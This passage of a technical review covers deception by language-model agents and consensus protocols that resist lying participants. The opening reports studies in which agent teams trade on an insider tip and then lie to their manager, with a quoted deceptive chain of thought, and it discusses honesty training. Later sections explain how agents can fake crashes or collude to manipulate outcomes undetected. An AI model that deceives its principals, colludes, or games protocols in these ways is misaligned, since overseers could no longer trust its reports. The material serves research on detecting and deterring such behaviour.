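The team structure may have contributed to this. The information agent's role includes passing on private signals, so the tip reaches the decision-maker as part of a colleague's work, often with a recommendation to act on it. Teams therefore differ from single agents in their roles as well as their number. The order in which the agents speak seems to matter less. For one 8-billion-parameter model in the harshest scenario, 85% of teams persisted in deception when each agent passed its work to the next and 78%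 when all three shared a discussion, compared with 24% of single agents.

Many of these reports were clearly lies. In one transcript, a Llama model privately writes that it acted on the tip and adds, "I therefore need to formulate a deceptive response." In another, the members of a Gemma team agree in advance to deny everything. But these are selected examples, and the percentages come from an automated judge. A human annotator agreed with the judge in all 700 runs checked, but applied the same criteria. The judge counts any committed purchase as insider trading, whatever the agent's reason, so an agent that truthfully reported buying on public information would count as deceptive. Such cases are probably rare, since the latest public analysis advises against buying.

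The scenario also pushes agents towards the trade. Managers warn that the firm may close, and in the published script two searches for safer investments find nothing. The script contains earlier thoughts written as if they were the agent's own, including a worry about the firm getting caught. A model might treat all this as a story and continue it in the expected way. That explanation should only partly reassure a designer, because a real agent that continued such a story would still send its manager a false report.

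Even the neutral prompt is not a clear test of whether agents misreport without being told to. It sets no profit goal, but the managers' messages do, and an agent that has broken a rule has a reason to hide it. There is still little evidence about agents that are not told to misreport and have nothing to gain from it. The number games come closest, but the researchers measured agreement, not whether honest agents misreported.

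The insider-trading study also shows a kind of deception that consensus protocols don't prevent. The three team members share the tip accurately with one another and then deceive someone outside the group. Their agreement doesn't protect that person, because all three may support the same false story. Likewise, if all seven schedulers wanted to keep their machines free, they could agree on a low figure without breaking the protocol.

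### Training the participant instead of changing the protocol

Protocols that rely only on messages cannot detect a false private value, so a developer might try to make agents less likely to send one. Onyame and colleagues trained their models on a general honesty dataset. Some examples teach a model to disclose harmful or deceptive goals it has received, and others teach it to admit earlier dishonesty. None involves insider trading, so the experiment tests whether honesty carries over to a new situation.

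The training has two stages. In the first, called fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce 10,000 honest answers. The second uses a smaller model from the same family, already trained for honesty, as a teacher. The larger model, the student, writes its own answers to new prompts. At each point in an answer, both models assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training then reduces the divergence

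D = Σᵥ S(v) · log(S(v) / T(v)),

where S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token v. Suppose the student is answering whether it knew about the merger and the only choices are "no" and "yes". If the student gives them 0.8 and 0.2 while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.36. If the student moves to 0.2 and 0.8, it falls to about 0.04. Because the student writes the answers, the teacher corrects it in the places where it would go wrong, including partway through a lie. Onyame and colleagues call the full method PACT.

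| Persistent deception, as a share of all runs | Before training | After fine-tuning | After PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Teams | 62% | 30% | 15% |
| Teams in the harshest scenario | 87% | 51% | 28% |

Extra data does not seem to explain the benefit of the second stage. In the harshest scenario, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on nearly twice as many examples reduced persistent deception in teams only from 28% to 26%, while PACT reduced it to 7%. Accuracy on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most 3.2 percentage points. In teams running the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, persistent deception rose slightly, from 10.8% after fine-tuning to 11.7% after PACT, although Onyame and colleagues say that the second stage helped every model.

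The results look less impressive as evidence of honest reporting, because the training mainly stopped agents from buying the shares. In the harshest scenario, the proportion of teams that bought fell from about 96% to 45%. Among those that did buy, the proportion that hid the tip fell only from about 91% to 83%. When asked directly, teams that had hidden the tip admitted it more often than before, but about three quarters still denied it or evaded the question. The schedulers' offence is the false report itself, so there is no earlier forbidden action for training to prevent. The fall from about 91% to 83% may therefore be the better guide to what training would achieve for them.

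Even if training greatly reduced misreporting, a protocol's honesty assumption could still fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven schedulers misreports 31% of the time before training and 6% afterwards. With f = 2, the assumption fails when three or more misreport in the same round. If they decide independently, training cuts such failures from about 38% of rounds to 0.6%, but if they always lie together, the assumption still fails in 6% of rounds after training. Training makes lies rarer, and the protocol limits the damage from those that remain, provided that the agents do not all lie at once.

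Training also works only on agents whose developers use it. A team that wants its machine left alone has no reason to install an honest scheduler, and it can write a prompt that works against the training. With the ruthless prompt, 11% of single agents and 25% of agent teams continued to deceive after PACT. Hardware attestation could prove which model a machine runs, but it would also have to cover the prompt.

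### Byzantine, rational or something in between

The Byzantine model allows any behaviour, so it covers these misreports, but it does not predict which false values agents will send. The misreports in these studies follow a pattern. The relay sent its messages in the required form, left many values unchanged, and kept the false ones within the possible range. The false values also favoured its own score. Trimming filters are weakest against plausible values like these.

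Choosing f is a more serious problem, because all seven schedulers may send low reports if each one's owner would gain from it. Aiyer and colleagues introduced rational participants for such cases, and their model describes the relay well. It predicts when the relay will lie and in which direction. It also suggests giving both drones an equal share of the team's score, so that the relay would gain nothing by swapping the two best cells.

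The rational model fits the other studies less well. Single agents bought the shares in about a third of runs, but a participant with fixed preferences should make the same choice every time in the same situation, unless it is indifferent. Teams lied about twice as often as single agents under the same system prompts and pressures, and the impostors gained no reliable advantage from deception. Many agents with the ethical prompt also deceived their manager, so the goal written in a prompt does not reliably predict what an agent will pursue. This weakens any equilibrium analysis, which requires the designer to know the agents' preferences. A designer can still use incentives to judge which reports to distrust and which way they are likely to be wrong, but the system also needs some tolerance for arbitrary faults to handle agents that do not follow their incentives.

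## Protocols for participants that lie when it pays

A rational participant in a consensus protocol wants the group to agree, preferably on its own favourite value. *Rational Consensus* (Halpern and Vilaça, 2020) describes these preferences with three payoffs: β₀ if the group decides on the participant's favourite value, β₁ if it decides on another value, and β₂ if it fails to agree, with β₀ > β₁ > β₂. For the scheduler that wants to keep its machine free, these might be 2 points for a planning figure of 12, 1 point for any other figure and 0 for no agreement.

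In this model, a participant enters the value it wants, even if that differs from its reading. The scheduler that reads 28 idle cores and enters 12 is therefore stating its preference correctly. The relevant lies are about which messages arrived and which agents have crashed. Deterring false readings requires penalties, which the next section covers.

### When nobody gains by departing from the rules

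A set of strategies, one for each participant, is a Nash equilibrium if no participant can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. "Better" usually means better on average, so checking for one requires the probabilities of everything a participant cannot see, such as who will crash. An ex post equilibrium doesn't depend on these probabilities, because no participant would change its strategy even if it knew in advance who will crash, when, and what the others want. This suits a designer who doesn't know how often machines fail, but a set of strategies doesn't qualify if a participant would gain by lying in even one crash pattern.

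Both definitions consider one defector at a time. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium: Solution Concepts for the 21st Century*, a set of lecture slides, uses a small game to show why that may not be enough. Each player picks 0 or 1. If everyone picks 0, each player gets 1 point. If exactly two players pick 1, those two get 2 points each and the rest get nothing. In all other cases, nobody gets anything. A player that switches to 1 alone loses its point, so "everyone picks 0" is a Nash equilibrium, but two players that switch together double their scores. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) therefore studies k-resilient equilibria, in which no member of a coalition of up to k players can do better even if the whole coalition defects.

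### A lie that looks like a crash

Crash tolerance gives a rational participant something to lie about. Bei, Chen and Zhang (2012) show this in *Distributed Consensus Resilient to Both Crash Failures and Strategic Manipulations* with three agents, which can represent schedulers that want 20, 22 and 24. The agents use a standard synchronous protocol that tolerates two crashes. For two rounds, each agent sends the others every proposal it has received, and then decides on the lowest.

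Suppose agent 1 sends its value, 20, to agent 2 in the first round and crashes before sending it to agent 3. An honest agent 2 would pass on the 20, and both survivors would decide on 20. But agent 2 wants 22, so it leaves the 20 out of its second message. Agent 3 sees only 22 and 24 and decides on 22. Agent 2 has in effect claimed that agent 1's message never arrived, and agent 3 cannot disprove this because a crash could have stopped the message.

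Agent 2 takes no risk, because it can wait for the second round's messages before it decides. It decides on 20 if agent 1 is still sending or agent 3's message contains the 20, and on 22 otherwise. The survivors always agree on a value that someone proposed, so agent 2 can get the value it prefers without violating any requirement of consensus. Bei and colleagues point out that Byzantine protocols don't prevent this manipulation either, since they guarantee only that the honest agents reach consensus.

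Two agents that try the same trick independently can do more damage. Suppose agent 3, like agent 2, prefers 22 to 20, and both receive the 20 in the first round but leave it out of their second-round messages. Agent 1 then crashes during the second round, after reaching agent 2 but not agent 3. Agent 2 decides on 20, but agent 3 finds no 20 in agent 2's message and decides on 22.

Agent 3 can sometimes catch the lie. If it hears from agent 1 in the second round, it knows that agent 1 was still running and must have sent its 20 to agent 2 earlier. But agent 2 can avoid detection by sending nothing in the second round, as if it had crashed. Agent 3 already has the 22 from the first round and still decides on it.

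### One possible crash is enough

Halpern and Vilaça prove that this problem affects every fair protocol. A protocol is fair if each non-faulty agent's value has at least a 1/n chance of becoming the decision. Suppose agent 1 of the seven schedulers wants 26 and the other six want 22.

1. If nobody crashes, fairness gives 26 at least a one-in-seven chance.
2. If agent 1 crashes before it sends anything, the others cannot tell this from a run in which all seven want 22. By validity, they decide on 22.
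3. Between these extremes, agent 1 may crash later and later, having sent more and more messages. Adding its messages one at a time, there must be one that first makes 26 possible. Suppose it goes to agent 4.
4. If agent 1 crashes right after sending that message, agent 4 can pretend that it never arrived. The others then behave as if agent 1 had crashed one message earlier, and decide on 22 for certain. Agent 4 wants 22, so it gains.

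Agent 4 gains only if it knows exactly when agent 1 crashed, but an ex post equilibrium must hold even for a participant that knows this. So no fair protocol is an ex post equilibrium if even one agent may crash.

The result does not contradict the synchronous protocols that tolerate several crashes. Those protocols guarantee only that the remaining agents agree, and agent 4 lets them agree while changing the value they agree on. A designer who counted agent 4 as one more faulty agent would therefore not prevent the manipulation.

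### Making the lie a bad bet

Real agents rarely know the exact crash pattern, so an agent that lies risks a worse outcome than if it had been honest. Halpern and Vilaça assume that crash patterns and preferences follow some probability distribution, and look for a protocol in which no agent gains on average by lying.

Their protocol picks one agent at random and adopts its value. They had little choice, because Allan Gibbard proved that with three or more possible outcomes (here 22, 26 and no agreement), this is essentially the only random rule that never rewards a false preference. An agent's entry matters only if that agent is picked, and in that case a false entry would only hurt it.

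In a simple but flawed version of the draw, each agent sends its value and some random numbers in the first round, and the agents forward everything they receive for f + 1 rounds in total. The sum of the random numbers then determines the winner. An agent that finds an inconsistency, such as more than f apparent crashes, refuses to agree on any value. This threat is meant to deter liars.

Suppose agent 2 crashes in the first round after reaching only agent 1, the only agent that wants 26. If agent 1 pretends to crash, agent 2's value drops out of the draw, while agent 1's value stays in because everyone has already received it. Agent 1's chance of winning rises from 1/7 to 1/6, a gain of 1/42. But if f other agents really crash, some agent counts f + 1 crashes and agreement fails. With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, lying raises agent 1's expected payoff if the favourable case is more than 84 times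 as likely as f real crashes. Since f crashes become less likely as f grows, designing this version to tolerate more crashes makes it easier to cheat.

In one of Halpern and Vilaça's two repairs to the draw, the agents find the earliest round in which no new crash appears and draw only among those still running in that round. Such a round always exists, because there are at most f crashes in f + 1 rounds. An agent that fakes a crash therefore usually drops out of the draw. If three of seven agents want 22 and one of them drops out this way, the chance of 22 falls from 3/7 to 2/6.

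Second, the agents use secret sharing to hide their random numbers until the last round, so that nobody can predict the winner while there is still time to interfere. Each number is the height of a random straight line at zero, and every agent receives one other point on that line. An agent learns nothing about the number from its own point, but any two agents can combine their points to recover it. This is one reason the protocol needs f + 1 < n, which leaves at least two survivors. Seven schedulers could tolerate up to five crashes.

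### Random numbers as receipts

An agent can also lie about others. For example, agent 1 may claim to have heard from agent 2 to hide that agent 2 has crashed. To prevent this, every agent sends each of the others a fresh random number from 0 to 6 in every round except the last, and the recipients pass these numbers on in the next round.

For example, agent 3 sends agent 2 the number 4 in the first round. If agent 2 is still running in the second round, it includes the 4 in its message to agent 1. If agent 1 claims in the third round to have heard from agent 2, it must show agent 3 the 4. If agent 2 crashed before reaching agent 1, agent 1 has to guess the number, with a one in seven chance of being right. If it guesses wrong, agent 3 notices and refuses to agree.

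With payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, a lie that depends on this guess earns at most 2/7 on average, because six times out of seven there is no agreement. Following the protocol earns at least 8/7, since even an agent whose value loses the draw gets 1 point. Following the protocol earns more for any payoffs in the assumed order, so the designer doesn't need to know their exact values. By contrast, the mechanism in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation* (Halpern and Teague, 2004) requires knowing the exact utilities.

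The opposite lie is to report a crash that never happened. Agent 1 needs no number to claim that agent 2 crashed, but agent 2 keeps sending messages, and anyone who receives one after the reported crash sees the contradiction. If agent 1 instead claims that agent 5 told it about the crash, and agent 5 has sent it nothing, agent 1 again has to guess a number.

The proof also needs two assumptions about crashes. The first, reachability, limits how often an agent is the only one with a piece of news. If M agents are not known to have crashed, the chance that the news fails to reach any other survivor without that agent's help must be at most 1/(2M), or about 7% for seven agents. Otherwise an agent could fake a crash to hide news of a real one. An earlier round would then look free of crashes, and the faker would still be in the draw.

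Burying the news can work in two ways, so its total chance of success is at most 2/(2M), or 1/7. Even if success always produced 22, the three agents that want it would have a chance of at most

1/7 + 6/7 · 2/6 = 3/7,

which is what they have if everyone is honest.

The second assumption, uniformity, is that two crash patterns are equally likely if they differ only in which agents crash. Agents may still crash together, as long as every group of the same size is equally likely to do so. Halpern and Vilaça consider this reasonable for identical computers, but not if one machine is known to be less reliable.

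### Coalitions that cannot afford to fail

Halpern and Vilaça's protocol handles a single defector. They say that a small variant also resists coalitions, but leave the proof for later work. Bei and colleagues had already addressed coalitions, but they assumed that failed consensus has a payoff of minus infinity for participants, so an agent lies only if it is certain that the group will still reach consensus.

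A protocol is (c, f)-resilient if it solves consensus with up to f crashes and no group of up to c agents can change its behaviour so that both of these hold:

- The agents still reach consensus in every possible crash pattern.
- In at least one crash pattern, some member of the group gets a decision it likes better.

The colluding agents must all have the same favourite value. Otherwise, an agent whose value was about to win could always enter an ally's favourite instead, and no protocol could resist even two colluders.

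Bei and colleagues use a fixed "dictator", agent 1, instead of a lottery. If agent 1 does not crash, its value is the decision. If it crashes before reaching everyone, the agents choose a successor from among those that missed its message. An agent that missed the message thus has less reason to claim that it arrived, because telling the truth may make it the next dictator. If an agent receives messages that no permitted crash pattern could explain, it decides on a punishment value, written ⊤, that nobody proposed. This violates validity, an outcome that every colluder wants to avoid.

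The number of colluders a protocol can resist depends on what it uses to detect lies and on whether the colluders can talk privately:

| Version | Colluders it resists (c) | Crashes it tolerates (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator sends its value in one message | 2 | up to n − 2 |
| Dictator sends its value in two halves | 2 | up to n − 1 |
| Two halves, with a random number on every message | n − 1 | up to n − 1 |
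| Any protocol, if colluders can talk privately between rounds | fewer than 2 | 1 or more |

When f is at most n − 2, an agent that fakes a crash risks being exposed by another agent that counts more than f crashes. When f = n − 1, counting crashes can no longer expose a faker, so Bei and colleagues split the value into two halves. Agents stop sending messages to any agent that seems to have crashed, so a faker may miss the second half and be unable to decide. The protocol also uses random numbers to make it hard for agents to pretend they received a message. Without the random numbers, three colluding agents can profit by doing this.

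None of this works if agents can communicate privately. If agent 2 has heard from agent 1 in a round and its partner has not, the two can share this information and conclude that agent 1 crashed. Agent 2 can then safely deny having received the message. Bei and colleagues state that this impossibility also holds for randomised protocols, but their proof relies on an earlier theorem that every such protocol has a dictator. Halpern and Vilaça point out that the theorem holds only for deterministic strategies, and they did not check which later results still hold. The impossibility is therefore less certain for randomised protocols.

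A protocol can become easier to manipulate when machines become more reliable. In an example with five agents, the randomised version resists three colluders if up to four agents may crash, but fails if everyone knows that at most two can. Once agent 1 has crashed, a colluder can safely fake a crash, because at least one of its two partners will survive to tell it the decision.

Halpern and Vilaça object to assuming that agents lie only when consensus is sure to survive, because this excludes too many lies. A scheduling agent may well accept a one-in-a-million risk of disagreement for a good chance of getting the figure it prefers. Yet Bei and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no protocol can resist even one rational agent if one other agent may crash. Both protocols therefore depend on strong assumptions. Halpern and Vilaça's requires the odds of crashes to have a particular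 form, and Bei and colleagues' requires agents that will not accept any risk of disagreement.

### Rational participants among Byzantine ones

The BAR model of Aiyer and colleagues, named after its Byzantine, altruistic and rational participants, allows arbitrary faults as well as the crashes considered so far. According to Bei and colleagues, a rational participant in that work departs from the protocol only if it would gain no matter who the Byzantine participants are and what they do. This caution makes it relatively easy to keep honest. The work also leaves out coalitions of rational participants, so it would not cover two schedulers that belong to the same team.

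Abraham and colleagues set a much stronger requirement, (k,t)-robust equilibrium, which combines k-resilience with immunity, meaning that up to t Byzantine participants cannot make anyone else worse off. According to Bei and colleagues, if such an equilibrium exists with a trusted mediator that collects everyone's input, participants can achieve one without the mediator by exchanging messages, provided n > 3(k + t). By this count, seven agents could cope with one rational defector and one Byzantine participant.

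For consensus, however, the equilibrium does not exist even with a mediator. Some agent's value must become the decision, and if that agent is Byzantine, it can propose the value the others like least. The others still agree, but they are worse off, so immunity fails. *Rational Agreement in the Presence of Crash Faults* (2021) defines a (k,t)-crash-robust equilibrium, which extends the definition by Abraham and colleagues to crashes instead of adopting the one by Bei and colleagues. It also lets rational coalitions and Byzantine players know every participant's type, while the others know only their own type and the limits k and t. A protocol that withstands such opponents does not depend on keeping the honest agents' identities secret.

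The table compares when a rational participant would depart from the rules under each definition.

| Definition | Faults | Coalition size | A rational participant departs if |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR | Byzantine | 1 | it gains whatever the Byzantine participants do |
| (k,t)-robust | Up to t Byzantine | Up to k | it gains in at least one scenario, even if it risks disaster in others |
| (c, f)-resilient | Up to f crashes | Up to c | it gains in at least one crash pattern and consensus survives in all of them |
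| Halpern and Vilaça's equilibrium | Up to f crashes | 1 | it gains on average |

### Which assumptions a language-model agent meets

Halpern and Vilaça, like Bei and colleagues, prove theorems and run no experiments, so both sets of protocols would protect a group of language-model agents only if the agents meet the theorems' assumptions.

A prompt can tell an agent to prefer some agreement to none, but the agent may not act on it. GPT-5.6 Sol agents were given this preference in the red-or-blue game of Jones and colleagues, but did not always agree. They had no protocol to follow, so the failures may reflect poor coordination more than different preferences. The preference can also be wrong for an agent's owner. If the schedulers use yesterday's figure when they fail to agree, and that figure was 12, the agent that wants 12 would benefit from the punishment and could trigger it at any time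 by sending a malformed message.

Honest agents could trigger the punishment by accident. With f = 2, Halpern and Vilaça's protocol takes three rounds, and seven agents send 126 messages in total. If a model garbles one message in a thousand, about 12% of runs contain at least one error that could end in punishment. A late reply can have the same effect, because an agent that misses a deadline counts as crashed. If it then answers in the next round, the others see a contradiction and refuse to agree. Both protocols assume known limits on message delays, but language models queried over a network often have no such limits.

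The threat of punishment works only if agents would carry it out, but the punishment is refusing to agree, which also hurts the agent that refuses. Halpern and Vilaça show that a slight extension of their protocol is a sequential equilibrium, meaning that each agent's response is still its best one after someone has broken the rules. The proof assumes that an agent that detects someone else's lie believes the liar has already refused to agree, so it loses nothing by refusing too. If it thought the others might not notice the lie, it would do better to stay quiet. The proof does not ensure that a language model would hold the required belief, and the model may well reason that one odd message doesn't justify abandoning the whole decision.

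Agents must also calculate correctly, or at least behave as if they had. In equilibrium an agent has no reason to lie, but one that overestimates its chances may lie anyway and prevent agreement. The relay drone that Huang and colleagues tested changed more values than it needed to, so it may not have calculated carefully. The proof also depends on the agent's beliefs about crashes. If three of the schedulers use one company's model and four use another's, an outage may silence the first three together but is unlikely to silence two from one group and one from the other. This violates uniformity, so the proof no longer shows that lying is unprofitable.

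The assumption about coalitions may be the hardest to satisfy. Agents that share a memory or a chat channel can communicate between rounds, and Bei and colleagues found that no protocol can tolerate even two colluders in that case. Copies of one model might settle on the same lie without communicating, because they reason alike.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by letting the model choose only its value and leaving the rest of the protocol to ordinary code. The code doesn't garble messages, passes on the random numbers correctly and carries out the punishment whenever the protocol requires it. Trusted hardware can stop the machine's owner from changing that code, but not from cutting the connection to make the agent appear to have crashed. The draw by Halpern and Vilaça makes that unprofitable for a single owner, as long as their assumptions about payoffs, timing and crashes hold.

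## Rewarding true reports of private state

If a scheduler reads 28 idle cores but reports 12, the other agents cannot detect the false report. A designer who wants the true figure therefore has to make reporting it the scheduler's best option. One way is to change the rule for combining reports, which requires no payments and no evidence of what the scheduler read.

### A combining rule that leaves nothing to gain

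Suppose three agents want the common figure to be as close as possible to 10, 20 and 30 respectively. If they report these values and take the mean, they get 20. The third agent can do better by reporting 60, because the mean of 10, 20 and 60 is 30. The first agent can similarly gain by reporting a value below 10. If reports must lie between 0 and 60 and each agent keeps adjusting to the others, they end up reporting 0, 0 and 60. The mean is 20 again, but the reports no longer show what the agents want.

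Under the median, the third agent gains nothing from a false report. Any report above 20 leaves the median at 20, and a report below 20 can only lower it. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) explains that an agent can move the median only by reporting a value on the other side of it, which pushes the result away from what the agent wants. A rule is called strategy-proof if truthful reporting is best for every agent, whatever the others report. A trimmed mean limits how far a false report can move the result, but an agent may still gain by sending one.

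Collusion doesn't help either. To raise the median above 20, some agent that wants 20 or less would have to report more than 20, and that agent would be worse off. This assumes that each agent cares only about how close the result is to the value it wants. An owner that controls two of the three agents can set the median to anything.

The argument works because the agents' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each agent has one ideal result and likes others less the further they lie from it on either side. In 1980, Hervé Moulin showed which rules that use only the reported ideals are strategy-proof for such preferences. Those that also ignore who sent which report, and never pick a result when another would suit some agent better and none worse, are generalised medians. *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020) describes a generalised median as the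 median of the n real reports and n − 1 "phantom" reports, which the designer fixes in advance.

With three agents there are two phantoms. Placing one at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median of the reports. If the agents report 10, 20 and 30, placing both phantoms at 0 gives the lowest report, since the median of 0, 0, 10, 20 and 30 is 10. Placing both at 15 gives 15. A designer who fears overloading the machines more than leaving them idle could use low phantoms to get a cautious figure without giving anyone a reason to lie.

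Groups that must settle several numbers at once, such as idle cores and free memory, can take the median of each separately. This remains strategy-proof if every agent ranks results by their straight-line distance from its ideal point. In *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, Jia (2026) compares the agents' total distance from the result with the smallest possible total. The ratio never exceeds about 1.55, and Jia proves that no other deterministic strategy-proof rule that treats three or more agents alike has a lower worst case.

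If there are at least three possible results and agents may rank them in any order, the only deterministic strategy-proof rules that can produce every result are dictatorships, in which one agent's favourite always wins. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently in the 1970s. For example, seven agents vote on repairs A, B and C, and ties go to the earlier letter. Three vote for A, three for B and one for C, so A wins. If the agent that voted for C prefers B to A, it does better by voting for B.

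A more important limitation for the schedulers is that the median, like the protocols of Halpern and Vilaça, elicits the result an agent wants rather than what it has read. A scheduler that has read 28 but wants a figure of 12 will still report 12. If the other four honest agents hold 20, 22, 24 and 26, this lowers the median of the five from 24 to 22. To get the reading itself, the designer needs evidence about it.

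### Fines set by a later audit

Sometimes the designer can check reports later. For example, job records may show next week how many cores were idle today, and the designer can then fine each agent according to how far its report was from the record.

Zhang and Liu's *Beyond Byzantine* (2026) bases its Organizational Consensus Algorithm on this idea. The algorithm is for company departments that must agree on a number, such as a budget, when each has its own reasons to distort its report. A department sends an update only when its situation has changed enough, and the group takes an average weighted by the square root of each department's trust score. Later, perhaps after a quarterly audit, each department receives a penalty.

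Suppose an agent's true value is x and it reports x + β, where β is its bias. The audit gives x plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The penalty is λ times the squared difference between the report and the audit, where λ is a weight that the designer chooses. On average it comes to

λβ² + λσ².

The second term does not depend on the report, so it has no effect on how much the agent lies. If each unit of bias brings a benefit of g, the agent maximises gβ − λβ². At the maximum, one more unit of bias costs as much as it brings in, so g = 2λβ, and the optimal bias is

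β* = g / (2λ).

The designer can therefore keep the bias within a tolerance ε by setting λ to at least g/(2ε). For a benefit of g = 1 per unit and a tolerance of ε = 0.05, λ must be at least 1/(2 · 0.05) = 10.

If the scheduler gains one point for every core it hides, its best choice is to hide 16 of its 28 cores when λ is 1/32, and half a core when λ is 1. No finite weight brings the bias to zero, because the penalty for a tiny lie grows with the square of its size, while the benefit grows in proportion to its size.

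An agent could also report honestly for a long time to build up trust, then tell one very profitable lie. Zhang and Liu compare the gain from that lie, ΔB, with its costs. The lie doesn't pay if

λβ² + (δ / (1 − δ)) · L ≥ ΔB,

where β is now the size of the single large lie, L is what the agent loses in each later period because nobody trusts it, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values the next period compared with the present one. Suppose the lie brings in 20 points, the immediate penalty is 10, and lost trust costs 2 points per period. With δ = 0.9, the future loss is worth 9 · 2 = 18 points, so the lie costs 28 and the agent stays honest. With δ = 0.8, the future loss is worth only 8 and the lie costs 18, so it pays. For an agent that expects its owner to replace it tomorrow, δ is close to zero and only the immediate penalty counts.

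### How far the theorem and the simulation can be trusted

The proof of the bias formula uses the approximation that each further unit of bias is worth as much to the agent as the first. Zhang and Liu also assume that the benefit is concave, so further exaggeration never gains more per unit than the first did. The true optimal bias is then at most g/(2λ), so any error in the approximation overstates the bias.

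Without concavity, the formula can be badly wrong. Suppose the scheduler gains nothing by hiding a few cores but gains 10 points once its report falls to 15, because the planner then skips its machine. Near the true value of 28, the benefit per unit is zero, so the formula predicts no bias for any penalty weight. But underreporting by 13 cores gains the scheduler 10 points and incurs a penalty of 169λ, so it benefits from lying whenever λ is below about 0.059.

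The proof also assumes that the benefit depends only on the agent's own report, but in a real group it usually depends on the combined result. If seven equally trusted schedulers average their reports, one that hides seven cores lowers the average by only one, so each hidden core brings it a seventh of the benefit it would get if its report alone set the figure.

Both results require an audit that is right on average. An agent minimises its expected penalty by reporting what it expects the audit to find, so if the records always miss four cores, the scheduler with 28 idle cores has a reason to report 24. Zhang and Liu acknowledge that a dishonest agent faces no consequences without an audit.

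Their evidence comes from a Python simulation, usually with 20 agents, none of them a language model. The default penalty weight is 1 and the tolerance is 0.05. In the part of the simulation that varies the weight, the benefit is 1 per unit of bias, so the theorem requires a weight of 10. At the default weight, the optimal bias is 0.5, ten times the tolerance.

Zhang and Liu report that bias disappears once the weight reaches 0.5. They get this threshold by dividing the largest possible benefit, 1, by the variance of the audit, 2. The threshold does not follow from their theorem, and the formula implies that a noisier audit makes lying easier to deter. The simulated "rational" agents follow a rule that sets their bias to zero above the threshold.

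| Penalty weight λ | Optimal bias under the theorem | Bias under the simulation's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 |

The sudden drop in bias that the paper presents as confirmation is therefore built into the agents.

Noise also penalizes honest agents. With a variance of 2 and a weight of 10, an honest agent loses 20 points per audit on average, while the best possible lie at that weight would gain it only 0.025. If the variance is known, a designer could return the expected 20 points to every agent without changing the incentives. Trust scores are harder to correct because the published rule only lowers them. At the default settings, an honest agent would lose about 0.2 of its initial score of 1 at each audit, so it would run out of trust after about five audits. In the simulation, honest agents keep almost all their trust, and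 the paper attributes their steady earnings to their incurring no audit penalties. A real auditor could exempt honest agents only if it already knew which ones they were.

The formula is still a useful rule of thumb when an audit exists and the benefit is smooth. The simulation adds little support for it. Zhang and Liu say their results depend on the chosen parameters and don't establish a general truthful equilibrium.

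### Making each agent pay for the others' losses

Payments can also remove an agent's incentive to misreport its value when the group uses the mean. *Faithful and Privacy-Preserving Implementation of Average Consensus* (Teranishi, Kogiso and Tanaka, 2025) assumes that an agent's cost is the squared distance between the group's result and its own value. Each agent then pays the sum of the other agents' squared distances, so its cost and payment together equal the total for the whole group. The true average minimises this total, so each agent does best when the group finds that average.

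In the example with 10, 20 and 30, honest reports lead to 20. The third agent bears a cost of 10² = 100 and pays another 100 for the first agent's distance from the result, for a total of 200. If it reports 60 and moves the result to 30, its own cost falls to zero, but it pays 20² + 10² = 500 for the other two agents' distances. The lie carried no penalty under the plain mean, but here it raises the agent's total by 300.

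Teranishi and colleagues implement this without a central agent that sees all the values. The agents average by repeatedly exchanging encrypted numbers with their neighbours, and a supervisor beforehand supplies random numbers that hide each contribution. Because the averaging stops after a finite number of rounds, an agent may still gain slightly by cheating, but the designer can make that gain as small as desired by adding rounds.

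In the paper's simulation, five agents hold the values 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1. When all follow the protocol, the agent holding 2 has a cost of 1.85 and pays 8.80, for a total of 10.65. (The paper gives 1.65, presumably a misprint.) When that agent refuses to move from 2, the others drift towards it, and its total rises to 14.43.

A cost of 1.85 means that the honest group settled near 0.64 rather than at the true average of 1, apparently because the links in the example do not satisfy the paper's own condition for reaching the average. Had the group settled at 1, the agent's total would have been 10, so the agent could have gained by exaggerating a little to pull the result up. The payments reward honesty only if the protocol computes the average.

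The scheme is expensive for the agents. In the three-agent example, they pay 100, 200 and 100, and the one that pays 200 got exactly the result it wanted. The payments do not sum to zero across the group, and an agent may be better off not taking part. Teranishi and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest treating the payment as a contractual fee for a coordination service. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) studies agents that train a shared model and may manipulate the updates they contribute. It finds a similar trade-off, in which agents have to pay more as the gain from cheating gets smaller.

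Agents can also defeat the scheme by colluding. Each agent announces its own squared distance, which determines what the others pay but not what it pays itself. If all the agents agree to announce zero, nobody pays anything and exaggeration becomes profitable again. Like the median, the scheme also assumes that an agent's value is the result it wants, so a scheduler that wants 12 would still enter 12.

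### Scoring reports against each other

If a report is never audited, other agents' reports may be the only evidence of whether it is true. Peer prediction uses those reports to score it. According to *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the method to elicit truthful information when the truth cannot be verified. It rewards an agent whose report helps predict what others report.

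Suppose two agents each run a quick, imperfect test on the same machine and report "idle" or "busy". Both see "idle" 40% of the time, both see "busy" 30% of the time, and they see different things the remaining 30% of the time. These probabilities come from an example in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016). Under the simplest scoring rule, each agent gets one point if their reports match.

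When an agent sees "idle", the other has seen the same with probability 0.4/0.55, or about 73%. When it sees "busy", the probability of a match is 0.3/0.45, or about 67%. So if the other agent is truthful, the best response is to be truthful too. Truth-telling is therefore an equilibrium, in which each agent earns 0.70 points per machine.

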